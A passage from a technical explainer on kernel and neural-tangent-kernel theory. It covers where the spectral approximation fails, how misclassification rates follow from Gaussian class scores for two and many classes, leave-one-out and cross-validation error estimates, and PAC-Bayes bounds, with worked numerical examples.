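They also compared several ways of making the prediction on one image task. Predictions from diagonalising a kernel matrix of 25,000 examples worsened as n approached 25,000, but those from the Hermite approximation did not. Treating the images as Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction gave a curve that was clearly wrong, so most of the accuracy comes from measuring how much the variance differs between directions.

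Three things break the approximation:

- **A narrow kernel.** If cⱼ₊₁γ₁ is not much smaller than cⱼ, the terms of the power series no longer separate. On synthetic data, the approximation failed once the width of a Gaussian kernel fell to about 1.
- **Too few effective dimensions.** The Laplace kernel and the ReLU kernels need inputs of nearly equal length. Karkada and colleagues measure this by (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², which counts the directions that carry most of the variance, and find that about 20 is usually enough. Unprocessed CIFAR-5m images have about 9. A Gaussian kernel, which is smooth, works even with few effective dimensions.
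- **Data far from Gaussian.** With a Gaussian kernel, agreement worsened from CIFAR-10 to SVHN to MNIST, and was worst on a table of mushroom characteristics. The approximation worked better on the more complex images.

These conditions limit how far the tests apply to ordinary networks. For the Laplace and ReLU kernels, Karkada and colleagues partially equalised the variances of the directions and scaled every image to the same length, which raised the effective dimension to about 21 on SVHN and 40 on ImageNet. The prediction therefore describes a network trained on images processed in the same way. In the NTK tests, the bias variance was three to four times the weight variance, which has the same role as a wide kernel. The coefficients of the power series for ReLU kernels eventually grow with the degree, so Karkada and colleagues cut the series off, usually at a degree between 5 and 10.

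The approximation doesn't cover convolutional networks, because their kernels depend on where pixels are. *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart, 2023) derives the spectrum for deep convolutional networks with non-overlapping patches and no pooling. Each hidden layer has its own group of eigenfunctions, each of which depends only on an input patch the size of that layer's receptive field. The largest eigenvalues belong to low-degree functions of small patches. The error formulas still apply because they require only a spectrum, but this spectrum or a numerical one has to replace the Hermite polynomials.

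### Binary labels, not one-hot

Every real-label task in these tests was binary, with targets of 1 and −1 and equally many examples in each class. The tasks included vehicles against animals and domesticated against wild animals on CIFAR-5m, and even against odd digits and prime against composite digits on SVHN. Karkada and colleagues used Gaussian and Laplace kernels for these tasks. Their learning-curve test of the ReLU NTK used synthetic targets, so these tests do not cover the case closest to a trained network, an NTK with real class labels.

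The split closest to a multiclass problem was one class against all others, which resembles one output of a one-hot classifier. But half of the examples came from the single class, which would supply only a tenth of a ten-class training set. Changing the proportions changes the distribution of the images, and with it the covariance matrix, the eigenfunctions and κ. Adding up ten of these balanced curves would therefore not give the squared error of a ten-class classifier.

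A proper test would keep the natural proportions and estimate the coefficients of all ten one-hot targets on a single sample. This would take little more computation than the binary version, because the orthogonal polynomials depend only on the images and each additional class requires one more set of inner products with the labels.

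## From class scores to labels: the sign for two classes, the argmax for many

The kernel's spectrum gives the mean and spread of the class scores. The probability of a wrong label follows from the differences between the true class's score and the others. With two classes there is only one difference, and the calculation takes one line. With C classes there are C − 1 differences that vary together, which creates errors that two-class theory does not account for.

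### One Gaussian score

Take a test input whose correct label is +1, and suppose that its score is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. The randomness may come from the initialisation, the training sample or both. The sign is wrong when the score falls below zero, which is μ/s standard deviations below its mean. The probability is therefore

P(wrong sign) = Φ(−μ/s)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. With two outputs instead of one, the relevant number is the lead f₁ − f₂. Its mean is μ₁ − μ₂ and its variance is Var f₁ + Var f₂ − 2 Cov(f₁, f₂). In the three-point example, class 1 led class 2 by 0.394 on average with a standard deviation of 0.232, so about 4.5% of initialisations rank class 2 above class 1.

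Real networks have finite width, so their scores are only approximately Gaussian. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021), in *Wide stochastic networks*, bounded the resulting error for a related model, a network with one hidden layer that draws new random weights for every input. The set of score vectors for which a given class scores highest is convex, and their version of the central limit theorem holds for all convex sets at once. The probability of a correct label therefore differs from its Gaussian value by at most order 1/√m. The bound holds for any number of classes C, but it grows with C.

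The formula gives the error probability for one test input, and the misclassification rate is the average of these probabilities over inputs. Averaging μ/s over inputs and then applying the formula gives the wrong rate. For example, if half of the inputs have a lead of four standard deviations and the other half have no lead, the error rate is 25%, but applying the formula to the average lead of two standard deviations gives 2.3%.

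### Two scores that should agree

Averaging over inputs has a neat solution if the label is the sign of some true function f\* and both f\*(x) and the learned score f(x) are Gaussian with mean zero as x varies. Let ρ be their correlation. One can produce such a pair by drawing a point in the plane from a round Gaussian distribution and taking its components along two directions at an angle θ, where cos θ = ρ. The components have opposite signs when the point lands in one of two opposite wedges, each of angle θ. A round distribution favours no direction, so this has probability 2θ/2π, and

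P(signs disagree) = arccos(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0 gives 50%, 0.9 gives 14%, and 0.99 still gives 4.5%.

Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Error Rates for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions*, used this formula for kernel ridge regression on labels of 1 and −1. Their equations for ρ need only the quantities that already determine the squared error. The sign of a standard Gaussian number u has a covariance of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 with u itself. The label therefore consists of 0.80 f\* plus a remainder of variance 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, which acts as label noise even though every label is correct. If the powers vᵢ² of f\* add up to 1, their result in the notation of the spectrum formulas is

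ρ = 0.80 Σᵢ rᵢvᵢ² / √(0.64 Σᵢ rᵢ²vᵢ² + E Σᵢ rᵢ²/n)

where rᵢ is the learnability of eigenfunction i and E is the squared error for a target 0.80 f\* with noise of variance 0.36. The table applies this to the two-level spectrum of the previous section, without a ridge and with f\* entirely in the ten large eigenfunctions.

| n | Squared error against the labels | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|
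| 10 | 0.88 | 28% |
| 30 | 0.53 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.44 | 11% |
| 300 | 0.53 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 36.7 | 46% |

A classifier that outputs zero everywhere has a squared error of 1. At n = 100 the regression's squared error is still a little under half of that, yet it labels 89% of new inputs correctly. In this model the squared error cannot fall below 0.36 with any number of examples, because the regression can learn 0.80 f\* but not the jump at zero. The misclassification rate has no such lower limit. Near n = 1,000, where there are almost as many examples as eigenfunctions, both errors rise because the regression fits the part it cannot learn with large spurious scores.

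The formula for ρ assumes Gaussian features, and Cui and colleagues apply it in a limit where it has not been proved. Their simulations still match it closely, and some real datasets show the error rates it implies. They also find that the maximum-margin classifier learns faster than the best-tuned ridge classifier. When the eigenvalues fall as 1/k² and the target is at the edge of the kernel's function space, halving the misclassification rate takes about four times as many examples with the maximum-margin classifier and eight times as many with the ridge classifier.

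### Shrinking a score does not change its sign

Multiplying f by a positive constant changes its squared error but not its correlation with f\*. This is why a classifier can be right where the regression fails. Survival and contamination make the point exactly. Write SU for the survival and CN for the standard deviation of the contamination. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that, for a true signal in a single Gaussian feature,

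excess squared error = (1 − SU)² + CN²

excess misclassification = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(SU/CN)

The second line is the arccos formula again, since the angle between the true and learned functions has tangent CN/SU. If only a tenth of the signal survives and the contamination is 0.01, the squared error is 0.81, close to the 1 obtained by predicting zero, but only 3.2% of the predicted labels are wrong. If a random fraction ν of the training labels is wrong, the signal shrinks by a further factor of 1 − 2ν but keeps its sign as long as ν is below one half.

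Muthukumar and colleagues also work out when this happens as n grows. They take n^a features, of which n^b have a large eigenvalue n^(a−b−c) and the rest have an eigenvalue of about 1, with a > 1 and b < 1. The true signal lies in one of the features with the large eigenvalue. The learnability formulas reproduce their thresholds. The small eigenvalues add up to about n^a and act as a ridge, so the eigenvalue threshold κ is about n^(a−1). The survival is therefore close to 1 if c < 1 − b and about n^(1−b−c) otherwise. The contamination from the features with small eigenvalues has a standard deviation of about n^(−(a−1)/2).

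| Range of c | Survival | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − b | Tends to 1 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| From 1 − b to 1 − b + (a − 1)/2 | Tends to 0, more slowly than contamination | Fails | Succeeds |
| Above 1 − b + (a − 1)/2 | Tends to 0, faster than contamination | Fails | Fails |

Success in the middle row can come slowly. With a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the ratio of survival to contamination grows as n^0.15, so doubling the ratio takes about 100 times as many examples.

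A very strong ridge is the simplest case of pure shrinkage. As the ridge δ grows, every score falls towards zero in proportion to 1/δ, and the squared error approaches that of always predicting zero. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) derives this limit for two classes and shows that the learned function keeps a fixed, informative pattern of signs, which is the same for the squared and hinge losses.

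### The highest of C scores

Over random initialisations, the scores of an infinitely wide network at a given input are independent Gaussians with a common variance s². Let μ_a be the mean score of class a. Write that class's score as μ_a + sz, with z standard normal, and hold z fixed for a moment. A rival b stays below it with probability Φ(z + (μ_a − μ_b)/s). Because the rivals are independent, the probabilities multiply, and averaging over z gives

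P(label a) = E_z[ ∏_{b≠a} Φ(z + (μ_a − μ_b)/s) ]

With two classes this reduces to Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/(s√2)), which matches the sign formula because the difference between the two scores has variance 2s². With more classes the integral has no simple closed form, but it is one-dimensional and so quick to compute numerically. Adlam and colleagues take the means and variances from the NNGP posterior, estimate the same probability by random sampling, and use it to measure the classifier's confidence.

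The table gives the probability of a wrong label when the correct class leads every rival by the same gap. Each cell also gives the union bound, (C − 1) Φ(−gap/(s√2)), which is the sum over rivals of the probability that the rival outscores the correct class.

| Classes | Gap of 1 s | Gap of 2 s | Gap of 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0% (bound 24.0%) | 7.9% (bound 7.9%) | 1.7% (bound 1.7%) |
| 10 | 65.9% (bound above 100%) | 32.6% (bound 70.8%) | 9.8% (bound 15.3%) |
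| 100 | 91.8% (bound above 100%) | 67.7% (bound above 100%) | 32.2% (bound above 100%) |

A gap that makes a two-class network reliable is far too small for 100 classes. The union bound overestimates the error because, when the correct class gets an unusually low score, several wrong classes score above it at once and the bound counts each of them. Even with 100 classes and a gap of five standard deviations, the bound is 2.0% and the true error is 1.2%.

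Equal gaps are the worst case for a given smallest gap. For most inputs, only a few classes have scores close to the highest, and then the union bound works well. In the three-point example, class 2 accounts for nearly all of the wrong labels, and including class 3 leaves the rate at 4.5%.

When s is small compared with the typical gap between the two highest mean scores, random initialisation changes the label only where those scores nearly tie. If this gap has density g near zero across inputs, a randomly initialised network disagrees with the label from the averaged scores on a fraction of about gs/√π of inputs. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) derives this form for a related model and shows that third-placed classes contribute only a term of order s². The multiclass problem then behaves like a two-class problem between the two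 leading classes at each input, and C affects the rate of disagreement mainly through g.

### Why the training sample makes scores dependent

The class scores are independent only over initialisations. A new training sample changes the weights b(x) of the training examples, which all the class scores share. With centred one-hot labels, the scores add up to zero at every input, so if one rises, the sum of the others must fall by the same amount.

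The size of the effect depends on the correlation between the two scores. Suppose the correct class's score is 2s higher than that of its only close competitor.

| Correlation between the two scores | Standard deviation of the lead | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 s | 2.3% |
| 0 | 1.41 s | 7.9% |
| −1 | 2.00 s | 15.9% |

Mislabelled examples move the problem towards the case in the bottom row. Each dog labelled as a wolf lowers the dog score and raises the wolf score by the same amount, and one variance per class cannot describe this link between the two scores.

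Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020) faced the same difficulty in *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification*, the first exact analysis of multiclass least squares. Their model draws each input from a Gaussian cluster around its class mean and fits a linear classifier, which corresponds to a linear kernel. Fitting each class separately gives the size of each class's weight vector but not the inner products between different classes' vectors, which are needed to compute the misclassification rate. They obtained these inner products by analysing an additional, artificial regression problem. The probability of a correct label is then the probability that the correct class's leads over the other C − 1 classes, which are jointly Gaussian, are all positive. *Large Dimensional Analysis and Improvement of Multi Task Learning* (2020) arrives at the same kind of integral for another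 least-squares method. In general, one has to estimate such an integral by drawing many score vectors with the right means and covariances and counting how often a wrong class scores highest.

Symmetry can make the dependence harmless. If every pair of scores has the same correlation, the shared part adds an equal amount to every score and cancels in the argmax. This happens in Thrampoulidis and colleagues' model when the classes are equally common and their mean vectors are orthogonal and equally long. The misclassification rate is then a value from the previous table, or between its columns, at a gap (in units of s) of

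u = (μ²/σ) √((1 − γ)/(μ² + Cγσ²))

where μ is the length of the class means, σ the noise in each direction, and γ < 1 the ratio of the input dimension to n. With ten classes, μ² = 10, σ = 1 and γ = 1/9, the gap is 2.83 and the error 12.5%.

A better classifier averages the training inputs of each class and scores a new input by its inner product with each average. Averaging removes the factor 1 − γ, raising the gap to 3 and lowering the error to 9.8%. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that this classifier gives the same labels as ridge regression with an infinite ridge. They also prove that if the class means are themselves random Gaussian vectors, no rule that uses the same training data can do better in the limit. In this model, an infinite ridge therefore gives the best possible labels despite having the worst squared error, so choosing δ to minimise the predicted squared error would give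 a worse classifier.

### Classes that shrink by different amounts

As the comparison of label codes showed, the argmax doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive factor or shifted by the same offset, but it can change when each class has its own factor. With two classes, the label depends only on the sign of one function, the difference between the scores. If this function is made up of eigenfunctions with equal eigenvalues, it shrinks by a single factor and keeps its sign. Separating C classes takes C − 1 such functions, and their eigenvalues are seldom all similar.

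Suppose h₁, h₂ and h₃ are independent Gaussian eigenfunctions, each with variance 1, and the correct class at x is the one whose function is largest there. On the two-level spectrum with n = 100 and no ridge, suppose also that h₁ and h₂ are among the ten eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, which have learnability 0.990, and that h₃ is among the thousand with small eigenvalues, which have learnability 0.090.

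1. The one-hot target for class c has a coefficient of 0.282 on h_c, because that is one third of the average maximum of three standard normals. It has a coefficient of −0.141 on each of the other two functions.
2. Regression multiplies each coefficient by the learnability of its eigenfunction. Averaged over training sets, the score of class c becomes 0.423 r_c h_c plus a term that is the same for all three classes.
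3. The argmax rule therefore compares 0.990 h₁, 0.990 h₂ and 0.090 h₃, where it should compare h₁, h₂ and h₃.

Class 3 now has the highest averaged score only where h₁ and h₂ are both negative or very close to zero. The averaged scores mislabel about 45% of its examples and 10% of those of each other class, or 22% overall. None of this error comes from label noise or an unlucky training sample. If all three functions had small eigenvalues, the averaged scores would make no mistakes, because the common factor of 0.090 would cancel, but their squared error would be much larger.

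Variation between training sets then adds to the error. The part of the scores that comes from h₃ has a standard deviation of 0.04 across inputs, while the lead of class 1 over class 2 varies between training sets by about 0.26. The labels from an individual classifier therefore barely reflect h₃. The total squared error does not show how the errors are divided among the classes, so a multiclass prediction should include the error rate of each class.

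### Rare classes

Class imbalance produces the same effect even when the classes are equally hard to tell apart. In the model of Thrampoulidis and colleagues, the covariance matrix of the one-hot labels is diag(π) − ππᵀ, where π lists the class frequencies. The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how much the labels vary along each contrast between classes.

Take three classes with frequencies of 45%, 45% and 10%, orthogonal means of length 2, noise of variance 1 and far more examples than dimensions. The contrast between the two common classes has an eigenvalue of 0.45, and the contrast between the rare class and the other two has an eigenvalue of 0.135. With equal frequencies, both would be 0.333. By the theorem, the linear fit recovers 64% of the contrast between the common classes but only 35% of the contrast that identifies the rare one. The rare class also has a lower constant term in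 the fit.

The classifier mislabels about 58% of the rare class's examples and 9% of the others. Even the best possible rule would mislabel 30% of the rare class, because it favours common classes in doubtful cases. More data of the same kind does not close the gap for a linear kernel, which lacks the nonlinear functions needed to express the true class probabilities. A kernel that has those functions can learn them with enough data, but the contrast for the rare class usually has a smaller eigenvalue and so takes more data to learn.

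A common remedy for class imbalance is to weight each example by the inverse of its class's frequency. Thrampoulidis and colleagues tested this on nine classes in 300 dimensions, and the theoretical error rates nearly matched the measured ones. The largest classes had the lowest error rates, most visibly under class averaging. Least squares reduced the difference, and weighted least squares came closest to removing it. But weighting changes b(x) in a way that depends on the labels, so the unweighted spectrum formulas no longer predict the error.

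### Bounding wrong labels by squared error

When the joint spread of the scores is unknown, the squared error still gives a guarantee. Let p_c(x) be the probability that an input x belongs to class c. The best possible rule chooses the class a with the highest probability. Suppose that the classifier chooses b instead, so that f_b ≥ f_a. Its extra chance of being wrong at x is p_a − p_b, and

p_a − p_b ≤ (p_a − f_a) + (f_b − p_b) ≤ √2 × √((p_a − f_a)² + (p_b − f_b)²)

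The first step adds f_b − f_a, which is not negative. The second holds because the sum of two numbers is at most √2 times the root of the sum of their squares. The last root is at most the distance between the whole score vector and the vector of probabilities. Averaging over x, and using the fact that the average of a root is at most the root of the average, gives

excess misclassification ≤ √(2 × excess squared error)

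Both excesses are relative to the lowest value that any rule can reach. For the squared error summed over classes, the scores f_c = p_c reach this minimum.

*Multiclass Learning with Simplex Coding* (Mroueh, Poggio and colleagues, 2012) proves the inequality for the simplex code with √(2(C − 1)/C) in place of √2. The two bounds are equivalent, because squared errors are C/(C − 1) times larger with the simplex code than with centred one-hot labels. For two classes the constant is 1, which matches the known result for labels of 1 and −1. The constant never exceeds √2, so the guarantee itself does not weaken as classes are added, though the excess squared error that goes into it may well grow.

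The root bound is often loose. In the previous section, the two-level spectrum with ten classes, n = 100 and no label noise had a squared error of 0.091. The root bound then allows a misclassification rate of up to 43%, while the simpler bound of twice the squared error allows up to 18%. The simpler bound is better when labels are nearly certain, but the root bound is useful when they are noisy because it leaves out the error that no classifier can avoid.

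The bound is tighter if near-ties are rare. Suppose the most probable class leads the next by t or less on at most a fraction Bt^q of inputs. When the classifier errs, the argument above gives (p_a − p_b)² ≤ 2D², where D is the distance between the scores and the probabilities at x. Mistakes with p_a − p_b above t therefore add at most 2/t times the excess squared error E to the misclassification rate. Smaller mistakes occur only at near-ties and add at most Bt^(q+1). Choosing t to minimize the sum of these two terms gives an excess of order E^((q+1)/(q+2)), the exponent that Mroueh and colleagues prove. With q = 1, B = 1 and E = 0.0001, the bound falls from 1.4% to about 0.65%.

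Both bounds rely on a geometric fact that *Multiclass Learning with Margin* (Vigogna, Meanti and colleagues, 2022) describes: the target of regression is a point, while the target of classification is the whole region of functions that give the right labels. With one-hot scores, a label cannot change unless the score vector moves by at least 1/√2 times the lead of the winning class. Regularisation can therefore move the scores far from the true probabilities while keeping them in the region that gives the right labels.

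### When no class has a majority

The more probable of two classes always has a probability of at least one half. With three or more classes, the most probable one may have much less, and some two-class methods then stop working. For example, no class reaches one half at an input where the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

Squared error works in this case. For each class, the score that minimises the expected squared error against a 0-or-1 target is the average target, which is the probability of the class. The ideal scores are therefore 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the argmax picks class 1, even though that label is wrong 60% of the time. Vigogna and colleagues prove the same result for the simplex code and any number of classes.

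The hinge loss of the support vector machine behaves differently when one trains a separate machine for each class against the rest. With a target of 1 for the class and −1 for the others, a class of probability p has an expected loss, for scores between −1 and 1, of

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 + f) = 1 + (1 − 2p) f

The expected loss is linear in f, so it is smallest at f = 1 if p is above one half and at f = −1 if p is below. In the example, no class has a probability above one half, so all three ideal scores are −1 and the argmax rule has to break the tie at random. A random pick is wrong two times in three, while the best rule is wrong 60% of the time. More data does not help, because the ideal scores do not show which class is most likely. The method works wherever some class has a probability above one half, which is always true with two classes except at exact ties.

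Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, found that a consistent two-class method can become inconsistent when extended to many classes, and gave a necessary and sufficient condition for consistency. *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses* (2019) credits Zhang with showing in 2004 that the one-against-the-rest hinge loss and two other multiclass hinge losses, which compare the classes directly, are inconsistent.

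This matters less for very wide networks, because the argument concerns the minimiser of the expected loss, while an infinitely wide network without a penalty fits its training labels exactly. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that with n examples and more than 10n ln n + n − 1 independent Gaussian features of equal variance (about 4,700 features for n = 100), every training example very probably lies exactly on the margin of the support vector machine. Each one-against-the-rest machine then agrees with ridgeless regression, so the argmax is the same as for one-hot labels. Their proof does not cover kernels, whose eigenfunctions are not independent.

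Even with the right target, a network may do poorly at practical sample sizes. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reports that one-hot training with squared error struggles in practice when there are many classes, and that researchers have proposed rescaling to fix it. Kernel theory suggests one possible reason rescaling might help, which is that larger targets raise the leads relative to the spread s from the random initial function. In the table of equal gaps, doubling the targets moves a ten-class network from a gap of one standard deviation to a gap of two and cuts its error from 66% to 33%. A two-class network's error falls less in absolute terms, from 24% to 8%.

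## Estimating the error from the training set alone

The spectral formulas need the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, and measuring those can take tens of thousands of labelled examples. With only the n training examples, one can still estimate the error by predicting each example from the others, which takes little extra computation with a kernel. One can also compute a bound, an upper limit on the error that holds for nearly every training set. The estimates have been accurate for neural kernels on problems with ten classes or more. The bounds are loose, become looser as classes are added, and have been tested mostly on problems with two classes.

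### Leaving out one example at a time

The leave-one-out error is the average, over the n training examples, of the error on each example when the predictor is trained on the other n − 1. Computing it for a neural network normally takes n training runs, but for kernel regression one matrix inverse is enough. With G = (K + δI)⁻¹, the regression's coefficients for one class are Gy.

1. Remove example i, fit the remaining examples, and let t be the resulting score at xᵢ.
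2. Put example i back with t as its target instead of yᵢ. The fit already gives t there, so it does not change, and the coefficient of example i is zero.
3. Changing the target from yᵢ to t changes that coefficient from [Gy]ᵢ to [Gy]ᵢ + Gᵢᵢ(t − yᵢ). This must be zero, so

t = yᵢ − [Gy]ᵢ / Gᵢᵢ

Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, prove the formula by the same substitution and extend it to classification. With C classes, GY has one column per class, and the i-th entry of every column is divided by the same Gᵢᵢ, so the formula gives C held-out scores for each example. The fraction of examples whose highest-scoring class differs from the label estimates the misclassification rate. With two classes and targets of 1 and −1, the held-out prediction is correct when yᵢ[Gy]ᵢ/Gᵢᵢ is below 1.

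This describes the average over initialisations. For a single wide network that started from f₀, the same argument applied to the targets y − f₀(X) gives yᵢ − [G(y − f₀(X))]ᵢ/Gᵢᵢ. The only extra information needed is f₀(X), the network's outputs on the training inputs before training.

### Six training points, one with a wrong label

For six unit vectors in three pairs, with angles of 60 degrees within a pair and 90 degrees between pairs, the NTK of the earlier network with one hidden layer is 2 on the diagonal, 0.942 within a pair and 0.318 between pairs. An example's own label cancels in the formula for t, so the held-out score of example i for class c is the sum of the weights −Gᵢⱼ/Gᵢᵢ over the other examples j of that class. Without a ridge, the weight is 0.439 for the other member of the pair and 0.050 for each of the remaining four points.

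Each pair is really one class, but suppose someone has labelled the sixth point as class 1 instead of class 3.

| Held-out point | Label | Score, class 1 | Score, class 2 | Score, class 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 0.489 | 0.100 | 0.050 | right |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 0.150 | 0.439 | 0.050 | right |
| 5 | 3 | 0.539 | 0.100 | 0 | wrong |
| 6 | 1, should be 3 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.439 | counted as wrong |

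The estimated misclassification rate is 33%, although the held-out prediction for point 6 matches its true class. The prediction for point 5 is wrong because the only similar example has the wrong label. If all the labels were correct, the estimate would be zero.

Point 5 also shows a weakness of the leave-one-out estimate that matters when there are many classes. No other training example has its label, so its held-out score for that class is zero. In the extreme case where the kernel makes all pairs of inputs equally similar, each held-out score is proportional to the number of remaining examples of its class. With C equally common classes, the held-out example's own class has one fewer example than the others, so it is never predicted. The leave-one-out error is then 100%, while the true error is 1 − 1/C. The effect fades as the number of examples per class grows, but with only a handful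 per class the estimate can be clearly too high.

### Tests on neural kernels

Bachmann and colleagues compared leave-one-out estimates of squared error and accuracy with test values for the NTK of a five-layer fully connected network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both with ten classes. The estimates followed the test values closely from n = 500 and were very precise at n = 20,000. The spread between runs shrank as n grew. At n = 5,000, the estimates also matched the test values for depths from 3 to 20 layers, with a gap of only 0.015 in squared error on MNIST.

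They also tried features from image networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. They retrained only the last layer, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which is kernel regression with the features of the other layers. They repeated this with random features from untrained networks. In terms of wrong labels, the results were:

| Network | Trained features: test | Trained features: leave-one-out | Random features: test | Random features: leave-one-out |
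|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 62.3% | 62.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.4% | 41.8% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| VGG16 | 43.4% | 43.2% | 70.7% | 70.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 27.5% | 28.7% | 48.3% | 50.1% |

No estimate is off by more than two percentage points, but the trained features came from a different dataset. If a network had learned its features from the same 10,000 images, each held-out image would already have influenced the kernel, and the estimate would probably be too low.

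The leave-one-out estimate also rises where the true error does. With random features from one hidden layer and 5,000 MNIST images in two classes, both spiked at a width close to 5,000, where the model can just fit the training set. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out squared error at this point grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples, assuming that the kernel matrix's eigenvectors point in random directions.

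All of these tests compare the estimate with the test error of a kernel predictor, not with that of a network whose layers were all trained on the same examples.

### Generalised cross-validation

Generalised cross-validation replaces each Gᵢᵢ with the average of all n of them. Summed over classes, its estimate of the squared error is

n Σ_c ‖Gy_c‖² / (tr G)²

where y_c is the column of targets for class c. For a positive ridge, this equals the squared error on the training set divided by the square of the average of δ/(δ + μᵢ), where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of K. In the six-point example every Gᵢᵢ is the same, so the two methods agree exactly. With correct labels, both give a squared error of 0.33.

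1/tr G estimates the threshold κ from the spectral theory, so generalised cross-validation has the same form as the Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator.

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested this estimate on the empirical NTKs of residual networks with 18 to 101 layers and datasets with 10 to 102 classes, using the same kernel for every class. Over a wide range of n and δ, more than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true squared error, in both absolute and relative terms. The correlation between predicted and true error was between 0.979 and 0.999 for each of five combinations of network and dataset.

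The predictions were slightly worse for small ridges. This agrees with their theorem, which bounds the error of the estimate by about √n/δ when the kernel and targets have typical size 1, and gives no guarantee for a ridgeless fit. The theorem assumes a random-matrix law that they could check only indirectly.

Generalised cross-validation estimates the total squared error but does not predict labels for held-out examples. Leave-one-out is therefore better for estimating a misclassification rate, and it takes no more computation once G is known.

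### A bound from the probability of the training labels

Unlike an estimate, a bound on the error holds with a stated probability if its assumptions are true. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to classifiers drawn at random from a distribution. The version relevant here uses the probability P that a random function from the NNGP prior labels every training example correctly.

If we draw many functions from the prior and keep only those that label all n examples correctly, we keep a fraction P of them.

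1. A function with a misclassification rate above ε passes all n tests with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ.
2. Averaged over training sets, the bad functions that pass therefore make up less than (1 − ε)ⁿ of the prior. Except on a fraction ζ of training sets, they make up less than (1 − ε)ⁿ/ζ.
3. If P is much larger than this, nearly all the kept functions have a rate below ε.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, use a sharper form. With probability at least 1 − ζ over training sets, the average misclassification rate ε of the kept functions satisfies

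−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2n/ζ)] / (n − 1)

The quantity ln(1/P) measures how surprising the labels are under the prior. If it is 1,000 for 10,000 examples, the bound on the error is about 10%.

Valle Pérez and colleagues merged the ten classes of each dataset into two groups of five and trained networks on 10,000 images. The table gives the average error and the bound for a network with four convolutional layers and for a fully connected network with one hidden layer.

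| Data (two classes) | Convolutional: error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bound ranks the datasets correctly and rises with the error as more labels are randomised. However, it is more than five times the true error on MNIST and close to the 50% error of random guessing on CIFAR-10.

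The estimate is also not fully guaranteed to hold for a trained network. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent chooses among the functions that fit the training labels roughly as the prior would, and they find close agreement in small experiments. Computing P exactly is infeasible for thousands of examples, so they approximated it with expectation propagation. At 1,000 inputs, this gave log-probabilities within about 10% of those from a simpler approximation, which is weak evidence of how close either is to the exact value. The prior is also the NNGP, although fully trained networks follow the NTK.

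### From random functions to kernel regression

Kernel regression returns a single function, but the bound above covers only an average over random functions. *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (Bernstein, Farhang and Yue, 2021) connects the two using the fact that when a plane cuts a Gaussian, or a Gaussian restricted to a convex region, the side containing the mean holds at least 1/e (about 37%) of the probability. So if the mean function mislabels an input, at least 1/e of the random functions mislabel it too. The mean function's error rate is therefore at most e ≈ 2.72 times the random functions' average error rate.

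They also replace the intractable ln(1/P) with a larger quantity that has a closed form. For targets of 1 and −1 it is

A = n(ln 2 − ½) + |K|^(1/n) [(½ − 1/π) tr K⁻¹ + (1/π) yᵀK⁻¹y]

where |K| is the determinant. The resulting bound for ridgeless regression is e times the PAC-Bayes bound with A in place of ln(1/P).

In their experiment on even and odd MNIST digits with an NNGP kernel, the bound for random functions was below the trivial level, but the bound for ridgeless regression was not. No other kernel could have brought the ridgeless regression bound below that level. The arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of K⁻¹ is at least their geometric mean, so |K|^(1/n) tr K⁻¹ is at least n, and A is at least 0.375n. The bound is therefore at least 31% for random functions and at least 85% for ridgeless regression. Bernstein and colleagues have a tighter version that uses P itself, but it applies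 to regression on different targets, which seem intractable to compute.

The experiment supports the idea behind the bound much better than it supports the bound itself. The error of ridgeless regression almost exactly matched that of a majority vote among 100,000 random functions, and both were well below the error of a single random function. A single network trained on labels scaled up 100 times also came close to the majority vote of 501 networks trained on smaller targets.

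### The same bound with many classes

Valle Pérez and colleagues leave problems with more than two classes to future work, and Bernstein and colleagues cover only the two-class case. The extension below is derived from their arguments, and neither paper tests it.

The three-step argument depends only on whether each label is right or wrong, so it holds for any number of classes. The only change is the event whose probability is P. The prior is now over C independent functions, one per class, and P is the probability that the argmax is the correct class at every training point. Equivalently, P is the probability that all n(C − 1) differences between the correct class's output and the other outputs are positive.

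If the kernel is uninformative, meaning that K is a multiple of the identity, the scores at different points are independent. Each class is then equally likely to score highest at each point, so

P = C⁻ⁿ and ln(1/P) = n ln C

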